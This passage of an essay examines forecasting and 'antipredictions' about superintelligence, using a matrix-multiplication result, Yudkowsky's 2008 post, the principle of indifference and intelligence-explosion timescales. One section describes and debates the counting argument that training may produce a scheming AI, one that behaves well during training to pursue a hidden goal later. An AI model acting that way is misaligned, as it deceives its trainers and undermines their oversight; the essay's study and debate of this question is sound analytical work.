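A mathematical result from 2026 shows how these conditions work outside chess. Multiplying two tables of numbers, each with n rows and n columns, takes about n³ multiplications by the schoolbook method. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 operations. The smallest exponent that any method can approach is called ω, and it can't be below 2 because the answer has n² entries. By 2024, researchers had lowered the upper limit to about 2.371, and many of them expected the true value to be 2 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The appeal of 2 was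 partly a matter of taste; *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (Quanta Magazine, 2021) reports that opinions about an exponent of 2 came down to a sense of how the world should be.

In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4. On 24 November it released a second AI-generated proof, showing that ω is exactly 9/4. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalled that colleagues had often told him they were extremely confident that ω was 2. He was even more shocked that anyone could prove that ω was greater than 2. He had never expected that to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

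The method was a creative surprise, because few people would have looked for a fact about multiplication in a problem about lists. The November proof assumes that some algorithm beats 9/4 and uses it to shrink networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. Repeating this would make the networks smaller than a separate proof allows, so the algorithm can't exist.

People could follow the October argument soon after seeing it, unlike the air conditioner. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) traced one of the argument's new devices to three existing techniques. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) reached the same bound with an elementary proof that also supplies the algorithms, which OpenAI's proof did not provide. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) extended the bound to every number system of the relevant kind and showed that this method cannot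 lower it below 9/4.

The result was harder to foresee than the chess case would suggest, even though the goal was clear. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi (2026) reports that OpenAI's model received about 4,000 problems for the October release, with instructions to resolve each one even if it was open. It produced papers in 372 families of related results, or roughly one family for every eleven problems. A forecaster who knew the model's goal and general ability would therefore still have been unwise to bet on success with any particular problem. Kasparov only has to be better than the amateur to win, but a mathematician, human or machine, has to be good enough for the problem, and nobody knew beforehand how hard this one was.

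The answer could not be predicted from the goal either, because any correct proof of the value of ω would have resolved the problem. Someone who was 90% sure that ω was 2 should have been at least as sure that a successful proof would give 2, since proving 2 requires only a fast enough method, while proving anything higher requires ruling out every possible method. That person would have been wrong about the value, even though they were right to trust the machine to resolve the problem. Similarly, the forecast that a superintelligence will organise society in whatever way best serves its goal could be correct but of little use, because we may be wrong about which way is best.

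The limits that mathematicians had already proved did hold up. Before September 2026, they knew that ω was between 2 and about 2.371, and 9/4 is in that range.

The November paper also contained a result that nobody had asked about and that a forecast based only on the stated goal would have missed. As a step toward its conclusion, the proof shows that testing a list of n items for duplicates takes at least about n(log n)^a logic gates, where a is some positive number. This grows faster than n. Researchers had tried since the early 1970s to prove any such bound for general circuits, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. OpenAI hadn't announced the bound, and outside researchers noticed it while reading the paper. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that one of them, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv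 University, thinks it could matter more than the result about multiplication.

### From one player to a society

Unlike a chess player, a society has no single goal. Its members want different things, and many can succeed only if others fail. If two masters play each other, the amateur can still predict that neither will give away a queen for nothing, but she can't say who will win, and making both players stronger doesn't help her. Likewise, if ten equally powerful groups of superhuman minds each want a different constitution, their intelligence gives her no reason to think any one of the ten is more likely. They might also settle on a compromise that none of them proposed.

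Some results are nobody's goal. Every driver in a traffic jam is trying to get home sooner, so a list of the drivers' goals would not include the jam. Smarter drivers might coordinate to avoid it, but that depends on whether they can make and keep agreements, which is a separate question from how smart each driver is. The answers to many questions about a future society, such as whether it will have cities or marriage, may depend on side effects like this.

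Forecasts about what nearly everyone wants or would exploit carry over better to smarter agents. Bostrom wrote in a 1998 comment on Vinge, which Yampolskiy quotes, that if several independent agents compete, economic rationality should make some of their behaviour predictable. Suppose the same goods sell for 10 in one place and 20 in another, and moving them costs 1. Any trader who notices can make a profit of 9, and traders who buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one push the two prices together. An observer can expect the gap to shrink without knowing who the traders are or what they will spend the money on, as long as nobody can keep traders out. The pipes and cables in Arbital's alien machine support a similar forecast. Agents with very different aims can all use energy, so predicting that they will want it is easier than predicting which of them will get it.

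The chess case would apply more directly if one agent, or one group with a single goal, gained control of everything. Its rivals' plans would then matter less, and a forecaster who knew the goal might foresee some features of the long-run outcome. She would need evidence of what the goal was and whether the agent or group could achieve it.

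## What an antiprediction is and how to calculate one

Forecasting from an agent's goal requires evidence about that goal, but antipredictions require much less evidence because they mostly deny outcomes that nobody had a good reason to expect. Yudkowsky explained the idea in the blog post *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* on 9 December 2008, late in his debate with Hanson. He argued that people's narrow experience makes outcomes that resemble human life seem to fill much of the space of possible answers, while everything else seems like a remote exception. Someone who corrects for this can make statements that sound startling but stay close to a maximum-entropy prior.

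Entropy measures how close a forecast is to having no opinion. If a question has 20 possible answers and nothing favours any of them, the entropy is 4.32 bits. A forecaster who rules out answer A completely, and treats the other 19 as equally likely, still has 4.25 bits of entropy, so she claims to know only 0.07 bits more than someone with no opinion. A forecaster who is certain of A claims to know all 4.32 bits, nearly 60 times as much, though "it won't be A" and "it will be A" may sound equally bold.

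### How the definition changed

Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the LessWrong forum, created an entry for the term on the forum's wiki. The earliest version defined an antiprediction as a statement of confidence that an event will not happen. Its purpose was to let people ignore a remote possibility and plan for everything else, because people tend to cling to such possibilities until thinking about them distorts their decisions. A related entry on the wiki counts "it's impossible to win the lottery" as an antiprediction. The statement is literally false, but according to the entry, it would mislead people less than telling them that they might win.

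Editors of the LessWrong wiki then disagreed about whether a spread-out prior was part of the meaning. One added hypotheses of near-maximum entropy to the definition. Another removed them, explaining in the edit notes that "maxent is just methodology". A later editor put the maximum-entropy prior back and complained that the page had long had a "completely wrong opening sentence". *Antiprediction*, the current version of the entry by Nesov, Yudkowsky and colleagues, defines the term much as Yudkowsky did in 2008, as a startling statement that isn't far from a maximum-entropy prior.

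The two definitions classify some cases differently. An early version of the entry linked to an essay in which Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine waking up with a blue tentacle in place of their left arm. The prediction that this won't happen is an antiprediction under the old definition, but the current definition excludes it because it surprises nobody and relies on what people already know about arms.

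Under the current definition, whether a statement is an antiprediction also depends partly on the listener. "You won't win the lottery" has the same probability whoever hears it, but it would startle only someone who thought he had a good chance of winning.

### The lottery ticket

Yudkowsky's first example came from a news story about a new national lottery in Australia. A reporter asked a man in the street what his odds of winning were, and he said, "Fifty-fifty, either I win or I don't."

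The man had applied the principle of indifference to two cases, winning and not winning. He should have applied it to the combinations of balls, since those are equally likely. The news story didn't include the rules, but a lottery that draws 6 balls from 45 has 8,145,060 combinations. With N equally likely cases, the probability that any particular one won't happen is 1 − 1/N, so the probability that a single ticket won't win the jackpot is about 99.99999%.

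"Fifty-fifty" is a very bold claim, though it sounds modest. A flat prior over the combinations has an entropy of about 23 bits. The man's prior puts half of the probability on his own combination and spreads the other half over the remaining eight million, so its entropy is about 12.5 bits. He is in effect claiming to have more than 10 bits of inside information about the draw.

He focused on his own ticket because it was the one he might buy, and the reporter's question had two possible answers. Psychologists have studied how much a question's wording affects the probabilities people give. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated experiments that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003. One version of a question asked how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two cases. Another asked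 how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven.

In the 2003 experiment with questions of this kind, 49% of the answers to the many-case wording were exactly one divided by the number of cases, compared with 19% for the two-case wording. Wording also mattered when people had some relevant information. After reading part of a job candidate's letter of recommendation, people gave the candidate a median chance of 40% with the two-case wording and 23% with the many-case wording. Ding and Feldman tested 603 Americans and again found the effect in most scenarios, though it was weaker. They didn't find it consistently when people had to choose between bets.

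Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people start by giving equal probability to each listed case, and then adjust too little for what they know. This would explain how a narrow outcome can seem likely just because somebody mentioned it. A forecaster who lists a hundred cases can instead give a likely outcome too little probability.

### Aliens and their jokes

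Many aliens in television science fiction walk upright on two legs and have two arms, five fingers on each hand and eyes where ours are. Viewers get used to this body because they have one themselves and because human actors play the aliens. Yudkowsky's antiprediction is that real aliens won't look like humans.

Nobody knows how many body plans are possible, but we can estimate the antiprediction's probability without that number. If similar pressures shape bodies on other planets, each of those five features might have a 50% chance of matching ours, independently of the others. All five would then match about 3% of the time, so the antiprediction would have a 97% chance of being true. If each feature had an 80% chance of matching, that figure would fall to 67%. The antiprediction is therefore fairly safe unless evolution strongly favours our design.

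Yudkowsky wrote, "If we meet aliens, they won't have a sense of humor." Predicting that aliens would have one is the narrower claim, because humour is one feature of one species among all the minds that could exist. His statement may still sound specific, as if something had removed a normal part of the mind, because every mind people know well has a sense of humour.

This antiprediction is weaker than the one about bodies. Carl Shulman, who also wrote guest posts for the debate, replied that useful traits may evolve repeatedly and humans probably have many such traits. Rhyme, for example, makes poems easier to remember for any creature whose memory links words that sound alike, even though it may look like a human oddity.

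His objection can be put into numbers. Suppose that 10% of human mental traits are generally useful, and that 90% of alien species share those, while only 1% share each of our other traits. If nothing shows which kind of trait humour is, the chance that a given alien species has it is

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 9.9%.

The antiprediction then has a probability of about 90%. If half of our traits are generally useful, the probability drops to about 55%. Another reader replied to Shulman that evolution probably has many other ways to solve the problems that humour solves, and that a mind without a social life might not benefit from humour at all. That is a reason to think humour is one of our quirks, but it relies on an argument about evolution, when the antiprediction was supposed to need very little argument.

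A different reader doubted that anyone could reason about a space of possible minds. Listing traits such as "humorous" and "not humorous" doesn't show which combinations of them a working brain could have. The rules of a lottery determine the possible outcomes and how likely each one is, but there are no such rules for minds.

### How long an intelligence explosion would take

In his last example, Yudkowsky asked whether an AI might go from below to above human intelligence in less than a week. Many people would find that absurdly fast, and he thought their reaction came from the pace of human life. Human brain cells fire at most about 200 times a second, and people plan in days and years, so durations of that size seem natural.

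To calculate an antiprediction about time, a forecaster can spread belief evenly over orders of magnitude, where each order is a factor of ten. A process is then as likely to take between 1 and 10 seconds as between 10 and 100 years. If the shortest possible time is A and the longest is B, the probability that the process takes between a and b is

log(b/a) / log(B/A).

The example in the wiki entry uses a range from nanoseconds (10⁻⁹ seconds) to centuries (10¹⁰ seconds is a little over 300 years), which covers 19 orders of magnitude. "One to three years" covers log₁₀(3), or about 0.48, orders of magnitude, which is about 2.5% of the range. The antiprediction that the process won't take one to three years therefore has a probability of 97.5%. Someone who ruled out those two years completely would be claiming only 0.04 bits of knowledge, whereas someone who predicted them with certainty would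 be claiming 5.3 bits.

An antiprediction becomes less probable as it rules out more. The interval from one day to a century covers about 4.6 of the 19 orders of magnitude, so "it won't take between a day and a century" has a probability of only 76%.

For AI, Yudkowsky used a much wider range, from the Planck time (about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, which physicists often treat as the shortest meaningful duration) to the age of the universe. This range spans about 61 orders of magnitude. A week is around 10⁴⁹ Planck times, which is not a special point on this scale.

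He then counted in computer operations. He assumed processors that perform 2 billion operations a second, and considered an AI that needs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁹ operations, one after another, to complete its intelligence explosion. Dividing by 2 billion gives

- 10¹⁵ operations: 500,000 seconds, or about six days;
- 10¹⁹ operations: 5 billion seconds, or about 160 years.

The interval covers 4 of the 61 orders of magnitude, or about 7%. The antiprediction is therefore a 93% probability that an intelligence explosion will take less than about a week or more than about a century. Yudkowsky called this "a pretty naive version of the timescale story", and the result depends heavily on using a logarithmic scale with those two endpoints.

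The claim also depends on an intelligence explosion happening. Yudkowsky made it only about an AI that "FOOMs", and the calculation doesn't show how likely that is. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 10% chance can accept all of the arithmetic and still not expect the predicted outcome. One reader complained that Yudkowsky kept arguing that such an event was possible as though this proved it was inevitable.

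Making many antipredictions is riskier than making one. If a forecaster makes 20 of them about unrelated questions, each with a probability of 95%, on average one will fail. The chance that all 20 hold is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

### Similar kinds of statement

An ordinary negative prediction relies on evidence against the outcome. In the same post, Yudkowsky imagined how indignant he would be if he woke up to find banks charging negative interest on loans. A reader replied that this had already happened, at least for a short while. Yudkowsky was confident because he had seen only positive interest rates all his life, and without that experience he would have had little reason to be. A prior spread evenly over rates from −5% to 20%, for example, gives negative rates a 20% chance. By contrast, we can deny that an alien will look human without any experience of aliens.

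One test Yudkowsky applied to his own predictions was to ask what he thought he knew and why he thought he knew it. The question helps to distinguish antipredictions from ordinary negative predictions. People make an antiprediction because no evidence singles out the outcome from a great many others, whereas an ordinary negative prediction is based on evidence that the outcome won't happen.

Antipredictions are for questions with no record of similar cases, which a base-rate forecast would need. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had seen what happened on a hundred planets in roughly our situation, he would be talking about that instead. Suppose 60 of those planets had gone through an intelligence explosion lasting one to three years. A forecaster should then give that duration about a 60% chance on the next planet, however narrow that range looks on a logarithmic scale.

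A contrarian forecast contradicts what most people think. If every expert expects a process to take one to three years, a contrarian might predict exactly 17 days, which is an even narrower target. "It won't take one to three years" also contradicts the experts, but it may no longer be a good antiprediction, because their agreement could be evidence for their answer. If they would be ten times as likely to agree on that answer when it was true as when it was false, its probability rises from 2.5% to about 20%, and the probability of the denial falls from 97.5% to about 80%.

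People who say "I don't know" often haven't assigned any probabilities. In an earlier essay, summarized in the LessWrong wiki's *Article summaries*, Yudkowsky accepts the phrase as a useful thing to say but thinks the speaker should still have a probability distribution. The man in the street may have meant that he didn't know. *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) discusses surveys in which a surprising number of people answer 50%, and suggests that many of them use "fifty-fifty" to express uncertainty rather than a probability. If the man had really believed he had a 50% chance of winning a million-dollar jackpot, he should have valued a ticket at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

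### A borderline case

The claim "An intelligence explosion will take less than a week" is harder to classify. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, reposted Yudkowsky's essay. The only commenter, DanielLC, thought the "less than a week" claim was not quite an antiprediction. He wrote that "less than a week or more than a century" would be one, but that choosing the shorter time takes some evidence.

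"Less than six days" arguably counts as an antiprediction, because it sounds startling but has a probability of 80% without further argument, since about 49 of the 61 orders of magnitude on Yudkowsky's scale lie below six days. But most of those 49 are durations too short for his processor to perform even one operation. If the scale starts at the time needed for a single operation, the probability of "less than six days" is only 56%, while the probability of "less than six days or more than 160 years" is still 85%.

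Yudkowsky also argued against the longest times, saying that an AI that needed more than a century would lose to a faster one. If this rules out everything above 160 years, the probability of less than six days rises from 56% to 79%. The argument may be right, but it assumes that there will be several AI projects with very different speeds and that nobody will stop the fast ones. These are claims about the world that need evidence, so DanielLC was right, and "less than a week" is an ordinary prediction that uses an antiprediction as one of its steps.

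## How the choice of cases decides the answer

An antiprediction's probability depends on how the forecaster divides up the possible outcomes and on the scale she spreads her belief over. In a lottery, the rules of the draw settle what to count. Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that we make dice perfect cubes and roll them with vigour so that each face is equally likely. No one has done anything similar to make the possible durations of an intelligence explosion, or the possible minds of aliens, equally likely.

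### The cube factory

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in *Indifference*, uses the example of a factory that makes iron cubes to explain the problem. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, the cubes' sides are between 0 and 1 foot long, and we know nothing else about the factory. We want the probability that a cube's side is shorter than half a foot.

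- Spreading belief evenly over side length gives 1/2.
- Spreading it evenly over the area of a face gives 1/4, because a side of half a foot makes a face of a quarter of a square foot.
- Spreading it evenly over volume gives 1/8, because the same cube has a volume of an eighth of a cubic foot.

All three calculations are about the same cubes. Spreading belief evenly over the nth power of the length gives a probability of (1/2)ⁿ, so a forecaster can get any probability between 0 and 1 by choosing n. With n = 0.15 she gets about 90%, and with n = 3.3 she gets about 10%.

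Knowing how the factory works would help. It is natural to spread belief over length if a machine cuts each side to a random length, and over volume if a worker pours a random amount of molten iron for each cube.

Physicists have met the same problem with particles. If two particles can each be in either of two states, counting them as we would two coins gives four arrangements, and the particles share a state in half of them. Photons behave as if there were only three equally likely arrangements, so they share a state two-thirds of the time. Electrons never share a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody could have worked out in advance which way of counting applies to which particle.

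### Jaynes's reply from symmetry

In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), the physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that critics had given up on the principle of indifference too soon. He applied it to whole problems instead of to outcomes. If two problems leave us in the same state of knowledge, we should assign the same probabilities in both, so details left out of the problem can't affect the answer.

His main example was a puzzle that Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. If someone tosses long straws onto a circle, how often is the part of the straw inside the circle longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? The answer is 1/2 if we spread belief evenly over the straw's distance from the centre, 1/3 if we spread it evenly over the points where the straw crosses the edge, and 1/4 if we spread it evenly over the possible midpoints of the part inside the circle.

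Jaynes noticed that the puzzle doesn't specify the circle's size or position. Only the first method gives the same pattern of lengths when the circle is made slightly smaller or moved slightly to the side, so he concluded that the answer is 1/2. He and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle on the floor, and 128 successful tosses fitted his prediction closely. He argued that only someone with extraordinary skill could produce different patterns on different circles. Philosophers still dispute whether symmetry determines a single answer, because the same symmetries can fit different procedures for choosing a line.

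Jaynes's approach leads to a logarithmic scale for a quantity that is always positive and whose unit doesn't matter. Van Fraassen shows that this partly solves the cube factory problem. If sides run from 1 to 3, the probability of a side below 2 is log 2 / log 3, or 63%. The areas of the faces then run from 1 to 9, and the probability of an area below 4 is also 63%. But this solution doesn't work if sides can be arbitrarily close to zero, because a logarithmic scale never reaches zero.

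Symmetry supports Yudkowsky's decision to spread belief about an intelligence explosion's duration over orders of magnitude, because the result is the same whether the forecaster measures the duration in seconds or years, or thinks about speed instead. But the answer also depends on the shortest and longest possible times, which symmetry doesn't determine.

The approach also fails on some problems with clear limits. Suppose a glass holds 10 cubic centimetres of wine and water, with at least 1 cubic centimetre of each. Spreading belief evenly over the logarithm of water's share of the total gives a 27% chance that at least half is water. Doing the same with the ratio of wine to water gives 50%. Jaynes admitted that he didn't see how to solve this, and suspected that the problem leaves so much open that no answer can satisfy every symmetry. Van Fraassen attributes the failure to the problem's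 mixture of addition and multiplication, since logarithms simplify multiplication but not addition.

### The explosion on a narrower range

Yudkowsky's scale ran from the Planck time to the age of the universe, and the interval from about six days to 160 years got only 7% of the probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks that an intelligence explosion could take anything from one hour to 1,000 years. The longest time is about 8.8 million times the shortest, so her range covers 6.94 orders of magnitude. The interval covers 4 of them, so its probability is 4/6.94, or 58%. The probability that the antiprediction is right, and the explosion won't take between six days and 160 years, drops from 93% to 42%, so she should expect it to be wrong.

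Other choices give other answers:

| How the forecaster spreads her belief | Under six days | Six days to 160 years | Over 160 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmically, from the Planck time to the age of the universe | 80% | 7% | 13% |
| Logarithmically, from one processor operation to the age of the universe | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Logarithmically, from one hour to 1,000 years | 31% | 58% | 12% |
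| Evenly by the year, from one hour to 1,000 years | 0.002% | 16% | 84% |

The widest range suits someone who knows only that the explosion is a physical process in our universe. Everyone in the 2008 debate also knew that it would happen on computers, so their priors should have excluded times too short for a single processor operation.

A forecaster needs more knowledge to set a lower limit of one hour. An AI that changes itself has to test whether the change helped. If reaching superintelligence takes 50 rounds of improvement and each test lasts at least a minute, the explosion takes at least 50 minutes. The forecaster might set the upper limit at 1,000 years because she wouldn't call anything slower an explosion, or because she expects another project to overtake it.

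These reasons can be challenged, since an AI might test its changes in milliseconds or find one large improvement instead of fifty small ones. If the forecaster lowers her limit from one hour to one second, the probability of the interval falls to 38% and that of the antiprediction rises back to 62%.

The problem with addition recurs if an explosion has stages. Suppose an AI first has to improve its software and then wait for factories to build better chips. The forecaster spreads her probability for the length of each stage evenly on a logarithmic scale from one hour to 1,000 years, and treats the two lengths as independent. The whole process can take less than six days only if each stage does, so the probability of that is at most 0.31 × 0.31, or about 10%, compared with 31% when she treated the explosion as a single process.

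### What readers of the 2008 post objected to

These figures illustrate DanielLC's point that "less than a week" needs evidence of its own. On the even scale, the antiprediction has an 84% chance of being true, but almost all of that probability comes from explosions lasting more than 160 years. Someone could therefore accept the antiprediction and still be nearly certain that a fast explosion won't happen. To predict a fast one, a forecaster needs evidence about how much computing an AI must do to improve itself and what might delay it.

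In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky described asking whether each possibility is "allowed to happen" or prohibited. This is a good way to avoid overlooking an outcome, but it doesn't measure how likely the outcome is. Phil, the commenter who accused him of confusing "possible" with "inevitable", also suggested that progress to the first genius-level AI might happen at a human pace, even if later improvements came much faster. To predict how long the explosion takes, a forecaster therefore has to state when it starts and ends.

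Another commenter, called Unknown, mailed Yudkowsky $10 as a bet. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone built a superintelligent AI without trying to make it friendly and the world didn't end. Interest aside, Yudkowsky's side of the bet makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of losing below 1%. In the same discussion, a different commenter gave a probability below 1% to a single AI suddenly improving itself and taking over the world. A broad prior over durations can't justify either figure, because both depend on what such an AI would want and could do.

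Shulman's objection that useful traits such as humour may evolve repeatedly is also about which cases to count. Humour looks rare if a forecaster gives every imaginable mind the same weight, but evolution favours designs that work. Engineering limits the range of AIs in a similar way, since somebody has to be able to build them.

Yudkowsky wrote that any claim about all minds describable in a trillion bits has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges accepts that so large a space contains very strange minds, but argues that nearly all of them have a negligible chance of ever existing. Gyges's reason is that engineers start from data that people produced and AI systems that already work, then change those systems step by step. Gyges compares Yudkowsky's reasoning to that of creationists who calculate the odds of a protein assembling by pure chance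 and leave out natural selection.

The comparison is a little unfair to Yudkowsky. He told Horgan that "artificial intelligence" is a name for everything in the space of possible minds outside the tiny dot of human ones, but he also said that someone who understood the space well enough could choose an AI from it that didn't want to hurt people. He and Gyges disagree mainly about how far the available methods of building AI allow this kind of choice.

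### Counting the possible goals of an AI

The dispute over imaginable minds became more technical in February 2024, when Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attacked an argument about scheming. An AI schemes if it behaves well during training so that it can later pursue a hidden goal. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, had set out the argument in a report:

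1. An AI that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well in training.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still score well, because it is only pretending.
3. So more of the possible high-scoring AIs are schemers.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope replied with a parody that applies the counting argument to an earlier experiment. Researchers had trained a neural network on 992 four-digit addition problems, and it learned to add pairs of numbers that weren't among them. By the logic of the counting argument, it should have memorised its examples and failed on everything else. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign an answer to every pair. About 10^430,096,561 of these get all 992 training problems right, and almost all of those give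 nonsense for the other pairs.

Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to answer their training examples almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new ones. Many of these bad networks were close to the good ones that ordinary training produces. The networks produced by ordinary training are evidently not a random sample of those that fit the examples.

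Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference. They considered the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply it only to variables that explain the others. The amount of iron poured, for example, explains the length of a cube's side. Under this restriction, a forecaster might be allowed to spread belief evenly over an AI's possible goals if the AI had a separate slot for its goal and the contents of the slot explained its behaviour. Belrose and Pope argued that training is unlikely to produce such a slot, and that "goal" is mostly a label people apply to patterns of behaviour. They put the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Belrose later explained that the part of the essay about goals was a fallback, because the counting argument fails without the principle of indifference, whatever goals turn out to be.

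Critics answered that the parody should count a network's internal settings, which training adjusts, rather than its behaviours, because many settings can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a network has 1,000 bits of memory. Memorising the examples fixes 500 bits and leaves the other 500 free, so there are 2^500 ways to do it. A general rule for addition fixes only 200 bits, which leaves 2^800 ways to follow it. The settings that add therefore outnumber those that memorise by 2^300 to one. Evan Hubinger made this kind of reply, and it answers much of the parody. It also raises the same problem as the cube factory, because the same network looks almost certain to fail if we count behaviours and almost certain to succeed if we count settings.

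Steven Byrnes, another critic, used the link between counting and simplicity to defend the original argument. He argued that a specification that leaves the goal blank is shorter than one that says the goal is helpfulness, and that random leftovers in memory could fill the blank with almost anything. He granted that deception takes extra computation, which counts against schemers, and that counting would give almost no evidence if AIs weren't capable of scheming.

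One reader answered such defences with an experiment from 2023. Researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game, but because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, the AI learned to go right. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training rounds was enough for the AI to learn to go for the coin, even though countless odd goals would also have fitted the new training. The reader also observed that after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that a coin's bias is near 60%, although almost all the biases we could have guessed are wrong. If some cases are much more probable than others, counting them isn't enough. A defender replied that a forecaster can weight the cases by any reasonable measure and most of the weight will still fall on AIs that don't do what we want.

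*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) applied Bertrand's puzzle to the dispute and recommended working out how training selects an AI before estimating what share of possible goals is dangerous. A commenter objected that friendly goals would occupy a tiny share of almost any space of possible goals unless someone built very specific information into it. The author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and replied that most DNA sequences that could produce something as smart as a mouse would produce a creature without legs, but evolution has given legs to many smart animals.

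By the end, the author's and the commenter's views were closer than they had seemed. The author accepted that counting provides some evidence. The commenter started with odds of about one in 10^9999 that a random superintelligence would be friendly, but raised this to about 50% after allowing for training. The commenter made up these numbers as an illustration, but they show how little the original count matters once someone has a view about training.

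In academic philosophy, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that opponents have mostly remained unconvinced by informal arguments that AIs will have the wrong goals. A growing number of theorists have therefore tried to prove mathematically that AIs will seek power because power is useful for many goals. These proofs don't require guessing which goal an AI will have, but anyone who proves something about "most goals" still has to choose how to count them.

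### Conditions for a sound antiprediction

An antiprediction is sound if it meets these conditions:

1. The cases cover every possibility, and the forecaster can justify their weights by how the outcome comes about or by a symmetry that really applies. The rules of a lottery do this, but a list of imaginable minds doesn't.
2. The range excludes whatever she already knows to be impossible, such as a computation that finishes before the processor has performed one operation.
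3. The statement stays probable on every scale and range that a well-informed person might defend.
4. Nothing she knows of favours the outcome she is denying, in the way that evolution favours useful traits.
5. She states what the antiprediction takes for granted, such as that an intelligence explosion happens at all, and gives that a probability of its own.
6. She only rules something out. If she goes on to choose among the remaining cases, she gives evidence for her choice.

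If a statement fails the third condition, the forecaster can still report how much the answer varies. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, encourages analysts to give more than a single probability when they have little evidence about a catastrophic risk. For the claim that an explosion won't last between six days and 160 years, the four choices in the table give probabilities from 42% to 93%, and quoting only the highest would be misleading.

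Narrow denials do much better. The claim that an explosion won't take between one and three years has a probability of 93% on the logarithmic scale from one hour to 1,000 years, 99% on Yudkowsky's scale and 99.8% on the even scale. It could still fail the fourth condition, for example if an AI needed a new generation of chips to improve much, and factories took two years to make them.

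## Why added detail makes a forecast less likely

A detailed forecast is a narrow one, because every detail rules out some of the ways things could go. The rule behind this is

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Every future in which A and B both happen is also a future in which A happens, so the pair can't be more likely than A. For example, a society can't be more likely to abolish both money and prisons than to abolish money. This holds even if one change would help cause the other.

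People often judge a detailed story more probable than one of its own parts without noticing the mistake. This is called the conjunction fallacy, and even professional forecasters seem prone to it.

### The experiment in Istanbul

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts at companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. A separate group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. Both groups used the same nine-point scale, from less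 than 0.01% to 50% or more.

The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few high answers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for an invasion of Poland and the suspension together. The narrower event was therefore rated more than three times as likely, when it should have been rated less likely, because a dispute over something else could also have led the superpowers to suspend relations. If half of the possible suspensions would have come with an invasion of Poland, a forecaster who gave the pair 0.47% should have given a suspension, with or without an invasion, 0.94%. That is nearly seven times the first group's estimate.

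The forecasters made a similar mistake about oil. They put the probability of a 30% drop in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman guessed that the effect was smaller here because people who imagine a large drop in consumption already think of high prices.

Their guess suggests a more charitable reading of the Polish result. No forecaster saw both statements, so none contradicted himself. The people who read about Poland may have learned of a cause that hadn't occurred to the others, and could reasonably have given higher estimates because of it. On this reading, the first group's estimates were lower because they hadn't thought of an invasion, not because they reasoned badly. Using separate groups did have the advantage, as Yudkowsky pointed out in *Conjunction Fallacy*, that nobody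 could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion", since they had no other statement to compare it with.

The more charitable interpretation doesn't explain people's answers when they saw both statements. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about Mr. F., a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack.

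In another version, students estimated what percentage of the men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks. 65% wrongly gave the narrower group the higher figure. When students were asked instead how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made this error, and the figure fell to 11% among those who also estimated how many men were over 55 before considering the combination. Forecasters can try the same method by imagining 100 possible futures and counting those that contain each event.

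### Multiplying out a story

For a story with n steps, the probability is

P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₙ given all the earlier steps).

Suppose a ten-step story about life after a singularity begins this way. AI takes over most office work, governments tax the companies that own the AI, the tax pays every adult an income, and people leave the big cities. If each of the ten steps is 80% likely given the earlier ones, the whole story has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Even a reader who finds every step convincing should expect at least one to be wrong.

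Added detail can be worth the loss in probability. Tversky and Kahneman observe that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation may be more valuable than a forecast of 3% to 12%, although the wider one is more likely to come true. The mistake is to judge a forecast more probable because it is more detailed.

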